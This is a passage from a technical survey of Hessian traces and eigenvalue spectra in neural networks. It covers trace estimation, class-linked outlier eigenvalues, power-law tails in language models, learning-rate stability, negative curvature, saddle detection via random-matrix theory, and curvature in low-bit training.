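Bolshim and Kugaevskikh estimate the trace of each layer's block of the Hessian H from a single Hessian-vector product. They draw one random-sign vector v for the whole network, compute Hv, and take the inner product of each layer's parts of v and Hv. The terms that link different layers average to zero over random draws of v. The computation must treat each shared weight as a single variable, including the weights of a convolutional filter, which are used at many positions. For the loss ½(wx₁ + wx₂)²,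 the second derivative with respect to w is (x₁ + x₂)². Treating the two uses of w as separate weights would give a trace of x₁² + x₂², which is 2 instead of 4 when both inputs are 1.

They recommend 5 to 10 draws per mini-batch, because at about that point the random draws add as much variance as the choice of batch, and more draws can reduce only the variance from the draws. But their variance formula leaves out the noise that entries linking different layers add to every single-product estimate. If 88% of a layer's squared entries link it to other layers, as in the Qwen model, the variance from the draws would be nearly five times what the formula gives, and more draws would be worthwhile.

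Layer traces were measured every 100 training steps to detect when image classifiers were memorizing wrong labels. With ten draws, this added at most 10% to the training time for networks of up to about 50 million weights. The method raised an alarm in 179 of 180 runs with partly random labels and a false alarm in 16 of 120 runs with clean labels. Calibrating the method required 20 clean runs for each combination of network and data set.

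For the last layer of a classifier there is no need to estimate the trace at all. The logits are linear in that layer's weights, so S is zero for its block. If h is the vector of features that enters the layer, each example contributes

|h|² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. The layer's trace is the average over examples. If the layer also has biases, |h|² becomes |h|² + 1. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) uses the exact trace, including biases, to compare a classifier's curvature on the same images before and after fine-tuning.

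*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) derives the formula for convolutional networks that average their features over the image before classifying it, and uses the trace in a measure of flatness (see section 8). On 150 random inputs with 140 classes, the formula took 0.023 seconds. Hutchinson's method with 500 draws took 3.3 seconds and had an average error of 0.009 on a trace of 6.75.

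The comparison doesn't show that Hutchinson's method is slow for large networks, because the test layer had fewer than 4,000 weights. Even computing its second derivatives directly took only 1.4 seconds. An error of about 0.1% is far smaller than most uses of the trace require. With 20 draws instead of 500, Hutchinson's method would take about 0.13 seconds and have an error of less than 1%. Unlike the formula, it also works for any layer or for the whole network.

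## What do the spectra of trained networks look like, and how much of them do the traces capture?

Trained networks have relatively few large positive eigenvalues and a very long tail of small ones, some of them negative. The large ones account for most of Tr(H²), while Tr(H) can come mostly from millions of small eigenvalues. One trace can therefore change a lot while the other hardly changes.

### One large eigenvalue per class

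The first clear measurements came from networks small enough for their spectra to be calculated exactly. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained classifiers with 18 to 434 parameters to separate two clouds of points in a plane. At the end of training, two eigenvalues were large and the rest were near zero. Larger networks had more eigenvalues near zero but still only two large ones. Researchers now call the isolated large eigenvalues outliers and those near zero the bulk.

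When the clouds overlapped more, the two outliers grew, although the weights stayed about the same size. This may be because the predictions were less confident, which raises the factor p(1−p) in the Gauss–Newton matrix G (section 3).

In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues tested whether the number of outlier eigenvalues follows the number of classes. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units on 2 to 50 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, with one class per cluster. The table shows the ReLU networks trained by full gradient descent. Tr(H) is the mean eigenvalue multiplied by the number of parameters.

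| Classes | Parameters | Outliers | Tr(H) | Tr(H) per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,022 | 2 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 4,115 | 5 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 4,270 | 10 | 0.130 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 4,580 | 21 | 0.259 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 5,510 | 49 | 0.639 | 0.013 |

The trace is almost proportional to the number of classes here. With mini-batch training it grew more slowly, from 0.036 for two classes to 0.37 for fifty. We can't work out Tr(H²) in the same way, because the paper gives the same number for the mean and standard deviation of the eigenvalues. If that were correct, the participation ratio would be half the number of parameters, which is hard to reconcile with a handful of outliers.

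Whether the number of outliers matches the number of classes also depends on how we count them. With a threshold chosen from the shape of the plot, as in the table, the count was within one of the number of classes in 13 of 15 ReLU networks. Cutting at the largest gap between neighboring eigenvalues gave a match in 11 of the 15. In tanh networks, the largest gap gave only two or three outliers, even with 20 classes.

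Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, applied the Lanczos method of section 4 to a network of practical size, the image classifier VGG11 with 28 million parameters, and again found about as many outliers as classes. Ghorbani and colleagues independently confirmed the pattern in 2019 and tracked the spectrum through training.

Papyan also measured the two parts of the Hessian separately. The outliers appeared in G at about the same positions as in the full Hessian and were missing from the residual part S, which supplied most of the bulk on the training data. S was never negligible compared with G in these measurements, although Sagun, Evci and colleagues had argued that it becomes negligible late in training if the errors are uncorrelated with the network's second derivatives. On test data, the spectrum of S was almost perfectly symmetric around zero, so its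 eigenvalues nearly cancel in Tr(H) but still add to Tr(H²).

Section 3 showed that a group of similar gradients produces one large eigenvalue, which suggests why classes matter. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, makes the argument more precise. For every training example, he computes the gradient that the loss would have under each possible label, not just the correct one. With C classes, averaging these gradients over examples gives C² means, one for each pair of true class and assumed label. The means produce a typical pattern:

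- one very large eigenvalue, from the overall mean gradient;
- C − 1 smaller outliers, from differences between the classes;
- about C² still smaller ones, from differences between assumed labels within a class;
- the main bulk, from differences between examples with the same class and assumed label.

For ten classes, that gives groups of 1, 9 and 90 eigenvalues above the main bulk. Papyan tests each cause by subtracting the corresponding matrix and checking that the feature attributed to it disappears from the spectrum. This is better evidence than a matching number of eigenvalues, because it ties each group to a specific set of gradients.

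### The spectrum of a language model

A language model is also a classifier. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and each entry in its vocabulary is a class. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained models with a vocabulary of 8,192 entries and 150 million parameters, excluding the embedding layers, on 3 billion tokens of web text. They used batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences and tuned the learning rate for each batch size.

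Earlier spectra of language models came from only 10 to 20 Lanczos steps, enough to locate the largest eigenvalues but not to resolve the tail. Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 steps, each over 10 million tokens. Each step produces a vector, and they had to store all 1,200 to keep them perpendicular, which took about 750 gigabytes across 16 processors. As a rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to 1/m² of the largest, so theirs reached eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest.

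Meterez and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by √ν, where ν is a running average of that weight's squared gradient. This is equivalent to stretching the weight axes, so the curvature relevant to Adam is that of a "preconditioned" Hessian, which is H rescaled by the same division. They measured both H and G, with and without preconditioning. Even the unpreconditioned versions include fixed learning-rate multipliers for the layers, so their absolute traces would differ from those of the plain matrices.

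With batches of 1 and 64, the spectrum had a head of about 8,000 eigenvalues, close to the size of the vocabulary. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for each token. This looks like the rule of one outlier per class on a much larger scale. Papyan's C² smaller eigenvalues would number 67 million here, about 40% of all directions, so it is hard to see how they could form a separate group.

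The head disappeared with batches of 1,024. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam. At small batch sizes, ν consists mostly of gradient noise, which is roughly proportional to curvature, so dividing by √ν turns a curvature h into roughly √h. They argue that at large batch sizes, Adam can completely cancel the differences in the unembedding layer.

Beyond the head, the i-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H in the tail. Between about the 100,000th and the 10 millionth eigenvalue, the tail had nearly the same shape for all three batch sizes, with or without preconditioning, especially for G. The tail's eigenvectors were spread across the types of layer roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each type. Neither H nor G changed much between the halfway point and the end of training.

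Without preconditioning, H and G always agreed in the head, and their tails agreed best at the largest batch size. With preconditioning, H and G agreed best in the head for small and medium batches but in the tail for large ones. Replacing H with G is therefore usually safe for the outliers and riskier for anything that depends on the tail, including Tr(H).

### What a power-law tail does to the traces

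Suppose first that the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i over all 150 million directions, which is close to the tail of G. The trace is then proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which adds up to 19.4, and the trace of the square to 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …, which adds up to 1.645. The ten largest eigenvalues contribute 2.93 and 1.55 to these sums, or 15% of the trace and 94% of the trace of the square.

Doubling the largest eigenvalue would raise Tr(H) by 5% and Tr(H²) by 182%. Halving every eigenvalue after the tenth would lower Tr(H) by 42% but Tr(H²) by only 4%.

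The result for Tr(H) depends strongly on the exponent:

| Exponent α | Share of the trace in the ten largest | Share of the squared trace in the ten largest | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 94% | 229 |
| 0.96, the tail of G | 11% | 93% | 476 |
| 0.65, the tail of H | 0.2% | 58% | 1.1 million |

These figures assume that all eigenvalues are positive and that one power law holds from the largest to the smallest. In the model that Meterez and colleagues measured, H has negative eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalues don't follow the tail's power law. But the contrast between the two traces doesn't depend on the exact exponent. For any α between ½ and 1, a range that includes both measured exponents, the sum of the eigenvalues keeps growing as the tail gets longer, while the sum of their squares approaches a limit.

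The 229 largest eigenvalues in the 1/i spectrum hold less than a third of the trace, so a participation ratio of 229 doesn't mean that only 229 directions matter. If the eigenvalues followed the 1/i law from the largest down, those too small for even 1,200 Lanczos steps to resolve would still make up about a quarter of the trace, but less than a millionth of the trace of the square.

*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also reports power-law tails, in both convolutional networks and language models, and offers an explanation based on maximum entropy. The models it studied had fewer than a billion parameters, as Granziol and Juarev point out, so it is uncertain whether the law holds for the largest models.

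Papers describe the power law with either a density exponent or a rank exponent, and the two are easy to confuse. If the density of eigenvalues near λ is proportional to λ^(−β), the number of eigenvalues above λ is proportional to λ^(1−β). Setting that number equal to the rank k gives λₖ proportional to k^(−s), with s = 1/(β−1), the conversion used in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022). A density exponent of 2 gives s = 1, which is the 1/i law. For the residual part of VGG11 on test data, Papyan's 2018 paper fits density exponents of 2.7 and 2.2 with two methods, which convert to rank exponents of 0.59 and 0.83. The language model's H has a rank exponent of 0.65, which lies between them. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the networks, data and matrices all differ.

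*Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) tries to explain the exponent as a product of two others. If the gradient's strength falls with rank k as k^(−γ), and curvature grows as that strength raised to the power a, then curvature falls as k^(−aγ). The measured a was close to 2 in the inner convolutional layers of two image classifiers, as expected if curvature behaves like a squared gradient. It deviated from 2 in the first and last layers and in a transformer, so there may be no single exponent for all architectures.

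### Curvature and the largest stable learning rate

A spectrum measured at one checkpoint would be of little use if the curvature changed soon afterward. To test how quickly it changes, Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss at a checkpoint with a quadratic approximation built from G, and continued training on the approximation. From checkpoints at 80% of training or later, the approximation predicted the true decrease in loss to within 10% for a further 5% to 10% of the run. From checkpoints in the first half of training, it stayed that accurate for less than 2% of the run.

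They then used the approximation to find how close training comes to instability. They froze Adam's scaling, varied the learning rate and the batch size by factors of up to four in each direction, and counted how many of ten runs diverged. Training mostly took place within a factor of two of the stability limit. This limit depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size for batches of 1 and 64, but on the learning rate alone for batches of 1,024.

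A simple case shows how the largest eigenvalue of G can set the limit for large batches and its trace the limit for small ones. Take squared error, and suppose that every example's gradient gᵢ has the same squared length c, so that Tr(G) = c. Let Δ be the distance from a perfect fit. A gradient step of size η on the whole data set multiplies the part of Δ along each eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, which is stable only if η is below 2/λmax. A step on a single example changes the squared length of Δ by

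−η(2 − ηc)(gᵢ·Δ)².

This is a decrease if η is below 2/c = 2/Tr(G) and an increase if η is above it. With one example per step, the limit therefore depends on the trace instead of λmax. In the 1/i spectrum, the trace is 19.4 times λmax, so the tail would lower the largest stable learning rate by a factor of 19.4. Language-model gradients differ in length and Adam rescales them, so this is only a rough guide to the experiment.

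In the same tests, Meterez and colleagues used the trace of the square to filter out sequences that could destabilize training. A weight tied to a rare token gets no gradient for long stretches, so its ν decays almost to zero and the next gradient produces a very large step. They estimated the Frobenius norm of each sequence's own preconditioned G and dropped the 1% of sequences with the largest values. Without this filter, nearly every setting diverged after a single spike.

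### Negative eigenvalues after training

Sagun, Evci and colleagues still found some negative eigenvalues after training long past the point where the loss stopped improving noticeably. These eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the outliers, and they made up about the same share of the spectrum in wider networks. Papyan also sometimes found negative eigenvalues in VGG11, even after hundreds of passes through the data.

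One explanation is that training stops near a minimum but not exactly at it. Consider the loss ½x²(2 + cos y), which is zero wherever x = 0. At y = 0, its curvature along y is −½x², a third of the loss with the sign reversed. This curvature is zero at the minimum, where x = 0, and negative for any other x. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicts from a similar model that the negative eigenvalues are proportional to the training loss, and reports experiments in which their sum was linearly related to that loss. We would expect something similar from Section 3, because all negative curvature comes from S, which is weighted by the remaining errors.

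Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, examined directions of negative curvature in a convolutional network with 3.3 million parameters trained on handwritten digits. They computed only the eigenvalues at the two ends of the spectrum. Directions with large positive curvature were stable during training, but the direction with the most negative curvature at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps. Along that direction, the quadratic approximation was accurate only over a short distance. Over longer distances, the loss curved upward more than the Hessian predicted.

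Yet the best step along a direction of negative curvature lowered the loss more than the best step along a direction of positive curvature. This possible reduction remained throughout training, so the optimizer was apparently not using it. Negative curvature can therefore matter for training even when it is far too small to affect either trace.

Some of the negative eigenvalues may come from the limited training data rather than from the expected loss on unlimited data. Granziol and colleagues, whose work Papyan's 2020 paper summarizes, modeled the training Hessian as the Hessian of the expected loss plus random noise. Suppose each entry of a single example's Hessian varies independently with standard deviation τ. Averaging over N examples leaves a noise matrix whose eigenvalues range from about −2τ√(D/N) to 2τ√(D/N). This noise would add nothing to Tr(H) on average but about D²τ²/N to Tr(H²),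 and it could create negative eigenvalues at a point where the expected loss has none.

This is no objection for the training loss. Sagun, Evci and colleagues calculated the exact Hessian over the training set, so the downward directions they found were real features of the loss they were minimizing. The question is still open for the expected loss. The noise model implies that 30 times as much data should make the bulk about 5.5 times narrower. Granziol and Juarev saw very little change in a small language model with that much more data. This is evidence against noise as the main source of the curvature they could resolve, but not against noise as the main source of the smallest eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues also report no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, but the comparison they show is for the preconditioned G, which has no negative eigenvalues.

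Preconditioning can make negative curvature much larger. In the language model's preconditioned H, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64, and significantly larger with batches of 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the feed-forward weights that read from the model's main stream of features. Meterez and colleagues suspect that some neurons there are nearly inactive, so their ν is close to zero and dividing by √ν inflates a small curvature. If so, a trace of the preconditioned Hessian may mostly reflect a few neurons that the model hardly uses.

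The number of negative eigenvalues is much less certain than their size. Alain and colleagues computed less than 0.01% of the spectrum, and the Lanczos method is least accurate near zero, where most of the negative eigenvalues are. Any count also depends on how close to zero an eigenvalue must be to be treated as zero.

### How engineers use the traces of single layers

The trace is spread very unevenly over the layers. In the language model, the unembedding layer has about 5% of the weights but contains most of the spectrum's head. If the spectrum followed the 1/i law and the largest 8,192 eigenvalues belonged entirely to the unembedding layer, that layer would account for about half of Tr(H) and more than 99.9% of Tr(H²).

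Engineers can use such differences when they compress a network by storing its weights with fewer bits. Rounding a layer's weights to a grid with spacing q adds an error with variance of about q²/12. By the noise formula of section 1, this raises the loss by about q²/24 times the trace of that layer's Hessian block. One more bit halves q and cuts this increase to a quarter, so a layer with four times the trace needs one more bit to keep the increase the same. HAWQ-V2, a 2019 method that builds on this idea, ranks layers by the average eigenvalue of each layer's Hessian block, multiplied by the squared rounding error.

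A newer use of the trace is in merging two models by mixing their weights. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, combine a mathematics model with a version trained to reason at length, aiming for shorter answers without losing accuracy. For each layer, they multiply the estimated trace by the squared distance between the two models' weights. The layers with the highest products keep the largest share of the reasoning model's changes. In a model with 28 layers, the products peaked near the beginning and the end, though that could reflect the weight changes as much as the curvature.

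On six mathematics benchmarks with 1.5-billion-parameter models, a simple merge averaged 41.5% accuracy. Setting each layer's share from the trace alone raised this to 43.2%, and using the weight change as well raised it to 45.9%. Yu and colleagues did not test the weight change without the trace, so it is unclear how much the curvature adds. Their best version reached 48.8%, compared with 45.6% for the best competing method.

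The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. The trace gives the expected rise in loss only for a weight change in a random direction, and training rarely changes weights at random. Yu and colleagues' derivation assumes that the mathematics model is near a minimum, but they measure the curvature on random tokens, for which it is unlikely to be. A high product for a layer means that adding the reasoning model's changes there should damage the original model most, which would seem to favor keeping less of that layer's change, not more.

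## Can the two traces tell a saddle from a minimum?

The two traces can prove that a critical point is a saddle, but only when upward and downward curvature almost cancel. Tr(H) is then close to zero while Tr(H²) is large, and a participation ratio below 1 guarantees eigenvalues of both signs (section 2). A positive trace doesn't rule out a saddle. In a large network, if total upward curvature even slightly exceeds total downward curvature, the two traces may not reveal a saddle with hundreds of thousands of downward directions.

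Suppose that a critical point has a million eigenvalues, each either 1 or −1. Tr(H²) is then a million whatever the signs are.

| Negative eigenvalues | Tr(H) | Participation ratio | What the traces prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0 | 0 | Saddle |
| 499,600 | 800 | 0.64 | Saddle |
| 499,000 | 2,000 | 4 | Nothing about negative eigenvalues |
| 400,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 | Nothing about negative eigenvalues |

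All four points are saddles, but the test works only if the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues differ by less than a thousand.

Trying random directions doesn't help distinguish a saddle from a minimum. The curvature along a random direction has mean Tr(H)/D and standard deviation about √(2Tr(H²))/D, so the mean is √(r/2) standard deviations above zero, where r is the participation ratio. For the saddle with 400,000 negative eigenvalues, that is 141 standard deviations. Practically every random step raises the loss, even though the loss falls along 40% of the eigenvectors. As Fort and Scherlis (2019) point out in *The Goldilocks zone*, curvature varies far more between eigenvectors than between random directions, because the curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues.

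### Index and loss in random landscapes

We can infer more from the traces about the index, the fraction of negative eigenvalues, if we know the shape of the spectrum. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, worked this out for a random function of D variables, where D is very large. They assume a Gaussian field, meaning that the function's values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. They also assume that the correlation between two values depends only on the distance between the points, so no location or direction is special.

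The probability density of the Hessian at a random point of this field depends only on the two traces. It is proportional to

exp(−(D/4κ²)[Tr(H²) − (Tr H)²/(D+2)]),

where κ is a constant of the field. For large D, the exponent is approximately −D²σ²/(4κ²) − Dμ²/(2κ²), where μ and σ are again the mean and standard deviation of the eigenvalues. This favors a small σ, but there are far more matrices with widely spread eigenvalues. The two effects balance at σ = κ, and the eigenvalues then follow a semicircular distribution from μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ. Changing its shape or width makes a Hessian less likely by a factor exponential in D². Shifting the whole semicircle costs only a factor exponential in D, so critical points with different losses have the same semicircle at different positions.

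The typical μ rises in a straight line as the loss falls, and σ stays constant. Bray and Dean give the index as the area of the semicircle below zero, which depends only on μ/σ. In this model, the two traces therefore determine the index:

| μ/σ | Participation ratio divided by D | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 7% |
| 2 or more | 0.80 or more | 0% |

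A participation ratio above 0.8D is enough to identify a typical minimum here, but proving that a point is a minimum without assumptions about the spectrum requires a ratio above D − 1.

Typical critical points below a threshold loss ε_c are minima. Just above the threshold, the index is approximately 0.60 × |(ε − ε_c)/ε_c|^(3/2), where ε is the loss per dimension. A point 10% above the threshold has an index of about 2%. The exponent is 3/2 because the semicircle's density grows as the square root of the distance from its edge, and the index is the integral of that density.

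Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, use a model closer to a network, treating both parts of the split H = G + S from section 3 as random matrices. They assume that the weights, data features and remaining errors are independent normal variables, and that G and S are "freely independent", which roughly means that their eigenvectors are unrelated. G then behaves like a random covariance matrix, and S has a semicircular spectrum centered at zero that widens as the loss grows. When the index is small, the number of negative eigenvalues again grows as the 3/2 power of the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold, and their simulations support this.

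Let φ be the number of parameters divided by the number of data points, and choose units in which the mean eigenvalue of G is 1. The model then implies

Tr(H)/D = 1 and Tr(H²)/D = 1 + φ + 2ε.

A higher loss therefore widens the spectrum and leaves its mean alone. In the Gaussian field it shifts the mean and leaves the width alone. Both changes produce more negative eigenvalues, but they affect the traces differently. The threshold loss is

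ε_c = (1 − 20φ − 8φ² + (1 + 8φ)^(3/2))/16,

which is 0.125 for φ near zero, 0.011 for φ = ½ and 0 for φ = 1. A network with as many parameters as data points would thus have some negative curvature at any positive loss.

The same traces can correspond to different indices in the two models. At a participation ratio of 0.66D, about 10% of the eigenvalues are negative in the Gaussian field, but none are in the Pennington–Bahri model with φ = ½. Trained networks also have a few large outlier eigenvalues that neither model includes. These outliers push the participation ratio far below D, so the table above would almost always give a trained network an index close to 50%, whatever its true index is.

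In the spin-glass model of *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), the lowest band of losses contains only minima. The next band also contains saddles with one negative eigenvalue, the one after that adds saddles with two, and so on. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) uses a more general model and finds that saddles with a vanishing fraction of negative eigenvalues don't exponentially outnumber minima. Any exponential excess of saddles in that model must therefore come from those where that fraction doesn't vanish.

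### Do real networks follow the theory?

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues tested the predicted link between index and loss on small networks. They searched for critical points with Newton's method, which divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. Near a saddle, dividing by a negative eigenvalue reverses the direction of the step, so the method moves toward the saddle and can find critical points of any index.

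For handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, half of the 200 searches started near weights that 20 training runs had passed through, and half started from random weights. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, each search started from one of 100 three-layer tanh networks trained for different lengths of time. The points the searches found lay along a rising curve of index against error. The spectrum also shifted toward negative values as the error rose, but it had a large peak at zero and was not a semicircle.

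They also proposed a "saddle-free" Newton method, which divides by the absolute value of each eigenvalue and so keeps moving downhill. On an autoencoder with seven hidden layers, ordinary stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0, and switching to the new method brought the error down to 0.57. This is consistent with training having stalled near a saddle, but also with it having stalled in a long, flat valley, because the new method also takes longer steps along directions with weak upward curvature. They had little success with a damped Newton method on a stalled recurrent network, which fits the saddle explanation somewhat better.

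The more serious problem is that the searches may not have found critical points at all. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) shows that both Newton-type methods and Pennington and Bahri's method, which minimizes the squared length of the gradient, can stop where the gradient is not zero. If g is the gradient of the loss, the gradient of ½|g|² is Hg, which is zero at every critical point but also wherever g lies entirely in directions with zero curvature. Network Hessians have many such directions.

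Their two-variable example is

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

At the point (√2, 0), the slope along x is about 3.3, but the curvature along x is zero, so searches that start nearby get stuck there. The only other curvature, along y, is 10, so Tr(H) = 10 and Tr(H²) = 100. The function keeps falling from this point to its only critical point, at x = −3, but someone who mistook (√2, 0) for a critical point would think it was a degenerate minimum.

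Frye and colleagues also tested these searches on a linear autoencoder, whose critical points are known exactly. Searches that continued until the squared gradient length fell below 10⁻¹⁰ gave the correct relationship between loss and index, but stopping at 10⁻² gave a very inaccurate one. When they added a smooth nonlinear activation to the network and kept the same data, no search showed the sudden acceleration that normally marks convergence to a critical point, and the final gradients were many orders of magnitude larger. Dauphin and colleagues didn't report how small their gradients were.

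The points where the gradient was flat but not zero showed a relationship between loss and index very similar to the published ones. This casts doubt on the earlier counts of saddles, but the correlation between negative curvature and loss may well be real. All negative curvature comes from S, which is weighted by the remaining errors, so we would expect more negative curvature at high loss whether or not the gradient is zero. The correlation can't show that bad local minima are rare, because it may hold at points that aren't critical.

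### Starting weights with unusually positive curvature

Fort and Scherlis measured Tr(H)/√Tr(H²), the square root of the participation ratio, at randomly chosen weights. These weights aren't critical points, so the ratio measures the balance of positive and negative curvature but can't be used to tell saddles from minima. To avoid computing the full Hessian, they computed the d by d Hessian of the loss on a random d-dimensional slice of weight space.

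In fully connected networks, the ratio was unusually high in a hollow shell around the origin, called the Goldilocks zone. It peaked at the weight lengths that a standard initialization method produces. This happened with both ReLU and tanh activations and on two image data sets. Convolutional networks showed a different pattern but also had unusually positive curvature.

At the standard starting length, the participation ratio was about 40. The average curvature along a random direction was therefore about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, yet only a slim majority of the eigenvalues were positive. A d-dimensional slice has nearly the same participation ratio as the full Hessian once d is well above 40. As d grows, the mean of the slice's eigenvalues stays the same but their standard deviation grows as √d, so the mean lies about √(40/d) standard deviations above zero. If the slice's spectrum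 is roughly a semicircle, nearly all its eigenvalues are positive in up to about ten dimensions, but about 44% are negative in a thousand. A small slice can therefore look like a minimum even when the full Hessian has hundreds of thousands of negative eigenvalues.

There is a simple reason why the trace is positive at these weights. Let L̄(R) be the average loss over all weight vectors of length R. Averaged over the same vectors, the trace is

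L̄″(R) + (D − 1)L̄′(R)/R.

Hills and valleys on the sphere cancel, leaving only the change in average loss with R. For short weight vectors, the loss is nearly constant because the outputs are close to zero. For long ones, it grows as a power of R because confident wrong predictions produce a very high loss. At the inner edge of the shell, the trace rises as the average loss begins to climb. At the outer edge, √Tr(H²) grows to about the size of the trace because the loss becomes much more uneven across the sphere, which Fort and Scherlis leave unexplained. So a positive trace at a starting point may show only that longer weight vectors have a higher loss on average, not that the point is in a valley.

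Vysogorets and colleagues showed that the high ratio isn't confined to the shell in weight space. For ReLU networks without biases, dividing the logits by a suitable number, the softmax temperature, restores the high ratio at any weight length. The high ratio depends on whether the largest eigenvalue of G is at least about as large as the largest absolute eigenvalue of S. At the usual temperature, very long and very short weights violate this condition, for the reasons given in section 3.

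Within the zone, the ratio is highest when the network is least confident. Their explanation uses a model from *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019), in which each class has its own average logit gradient and individual examples scatter around it. Let q be the variance of this scatter divided by the variance of the class averages. For a large network that gives K classes equal probability, the model's formula for the participation ratio of G approaches

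(K − 1)(1 + q)².

With ten classes and no scatter, this is 9. The measured value of about 40 would correspond to q of about 1.1. If the predictions become nearly certain, the factor K − 1 falls to 1. Low confidence also explains why Fort and Scherlis found a lower initial loss at starting points with a higher ratio, since confident guesses from a random network produce a high loss.

A high ratio doesn't reliably identify a good starting point. Fort and Scherlis found hints that higher values lead to faster training on handwritten digits, and that training within a random slice works only if the slice passes through the shell. But Vysogorets and colleagues found that when they multiplied a convolutional network's starting weights by more than 1.8, it never did better than chance at any learning rate they tried, even though the zone extended to a factor of 18. Networks that started outside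 the zone with very small weights often trained well once their weights had grown enough to enter it.

### Two-dimensional pictures of the loss

Researchers often plot the loss on a plane through the trained weights, using two random directions. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) show in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* that these plots usually misrepresent saddles. If the entries of both directions are independent and standard normal, the average 2 by 2 Hessian of the plot has Tr(H) in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. On average, a saddle therefore looks like a minimum if Tr(H) is positive, a maximum if Tr(H) is negative, and a flat region if Tr(H) is close to zero.

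Individual plots can still show a saddle. If many eigenvalues contribute to Tr(H²), the entries of the 2 by 2 Hessian are approximately normal, and the chance that its two eigenvalues have opposite signs is about

0.71 × e^(−r/4),

where r is again the participation ratio. This is 71% when the trace is zero, 26% at r = 4 and 0.003% at r = 40. Random plots thus reveal saddles mainly where the two traces already prove them, and making more plots helps little once r is large.

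The same plots can still give the trace. At a critical point, the average rise in loss over many random directions gives Tr(H) by the noise formula of section 1, without any Hessian-vector products. To see a saddle, Böttcher and Wheeler recommend plotting the loss along the eigenvectors with the largest and the most negative eigenvalues rather than along random directions, and they do this for networks with up to about seven million parameters.

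### Saddles where both traces are zero

As section 1 showed, even the full Hessian may not determine the type of a degenerate critical point. For example, x³ − 3xy² and x⁴ + y⁴ both have a critical point at the origin, where all their second derivatives are zero, so Tr(H) = Tr(H²) = 0 for both. The origin is a saddle of the first function, which is negative on one side of the origin along the x-axis and positive on the other, but it is a minimum of the second.

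Computing the traces slightly away from the origin can help. The Hessian of x³ − 3xy² has diagonal entries 6x and −6x and off-diagonal entries −6y. Its trace is zero everywhere, while Tr(H²) = 72(x² + y²). At a distance ρ > 0 from the origin, the eigenvalues are 6ρ and −6ρ, so the participation ratio is zero at every nearby point. The Hessian of x⁴ + y⁴ has no negative eigenvalues at any point.

Networks have saddles like this too. Adding a third layer to the two-weight network of section 1 gives the loss ½(abc − 1)², which is approximately ½ − abc near the origin. The product abc has no second-order terms, so the Hessian and both traces are zero at the origin. But the origin is still a saddle, because the loss falls if all three weights become slightly positive and rises if all three become slightly negative. The traces can't distinguish this saddle from a completely flat region, although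 they were enough to identify the two-layer network's saddle at the origin, where Tr(H²) was 2 and the participation ratio was 0.

### Does low-precision training get stuck near saddles?

*WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models stored with very few bits per weight train slowly because they get stuck in flat regions around saddle points. In quantization-aware training, an optimizer updates precise weights, but the model computes its predictions from rounded copies. The paper examines a LLaMA-3 model with about a billion parameters, trained with 1 to 4 bits per weight. It estimates the spectrum using the Lanczos method of section 4, with 200 random vectors, 100 steps per vector and 200,000 training tokens.

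After 80,000 training steps, the weights in the transformer layers had positive and negative eigenvalues in comparable proportions. With 3 bits, the share of eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 had grown from 7% to 41%. Lower precision gave an even flatter spectrum:

| Bits per weight | Share of eigenvalues near zero | Largest absolute eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 6.2 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.6 |
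| 1 | 63% | 0.9 |

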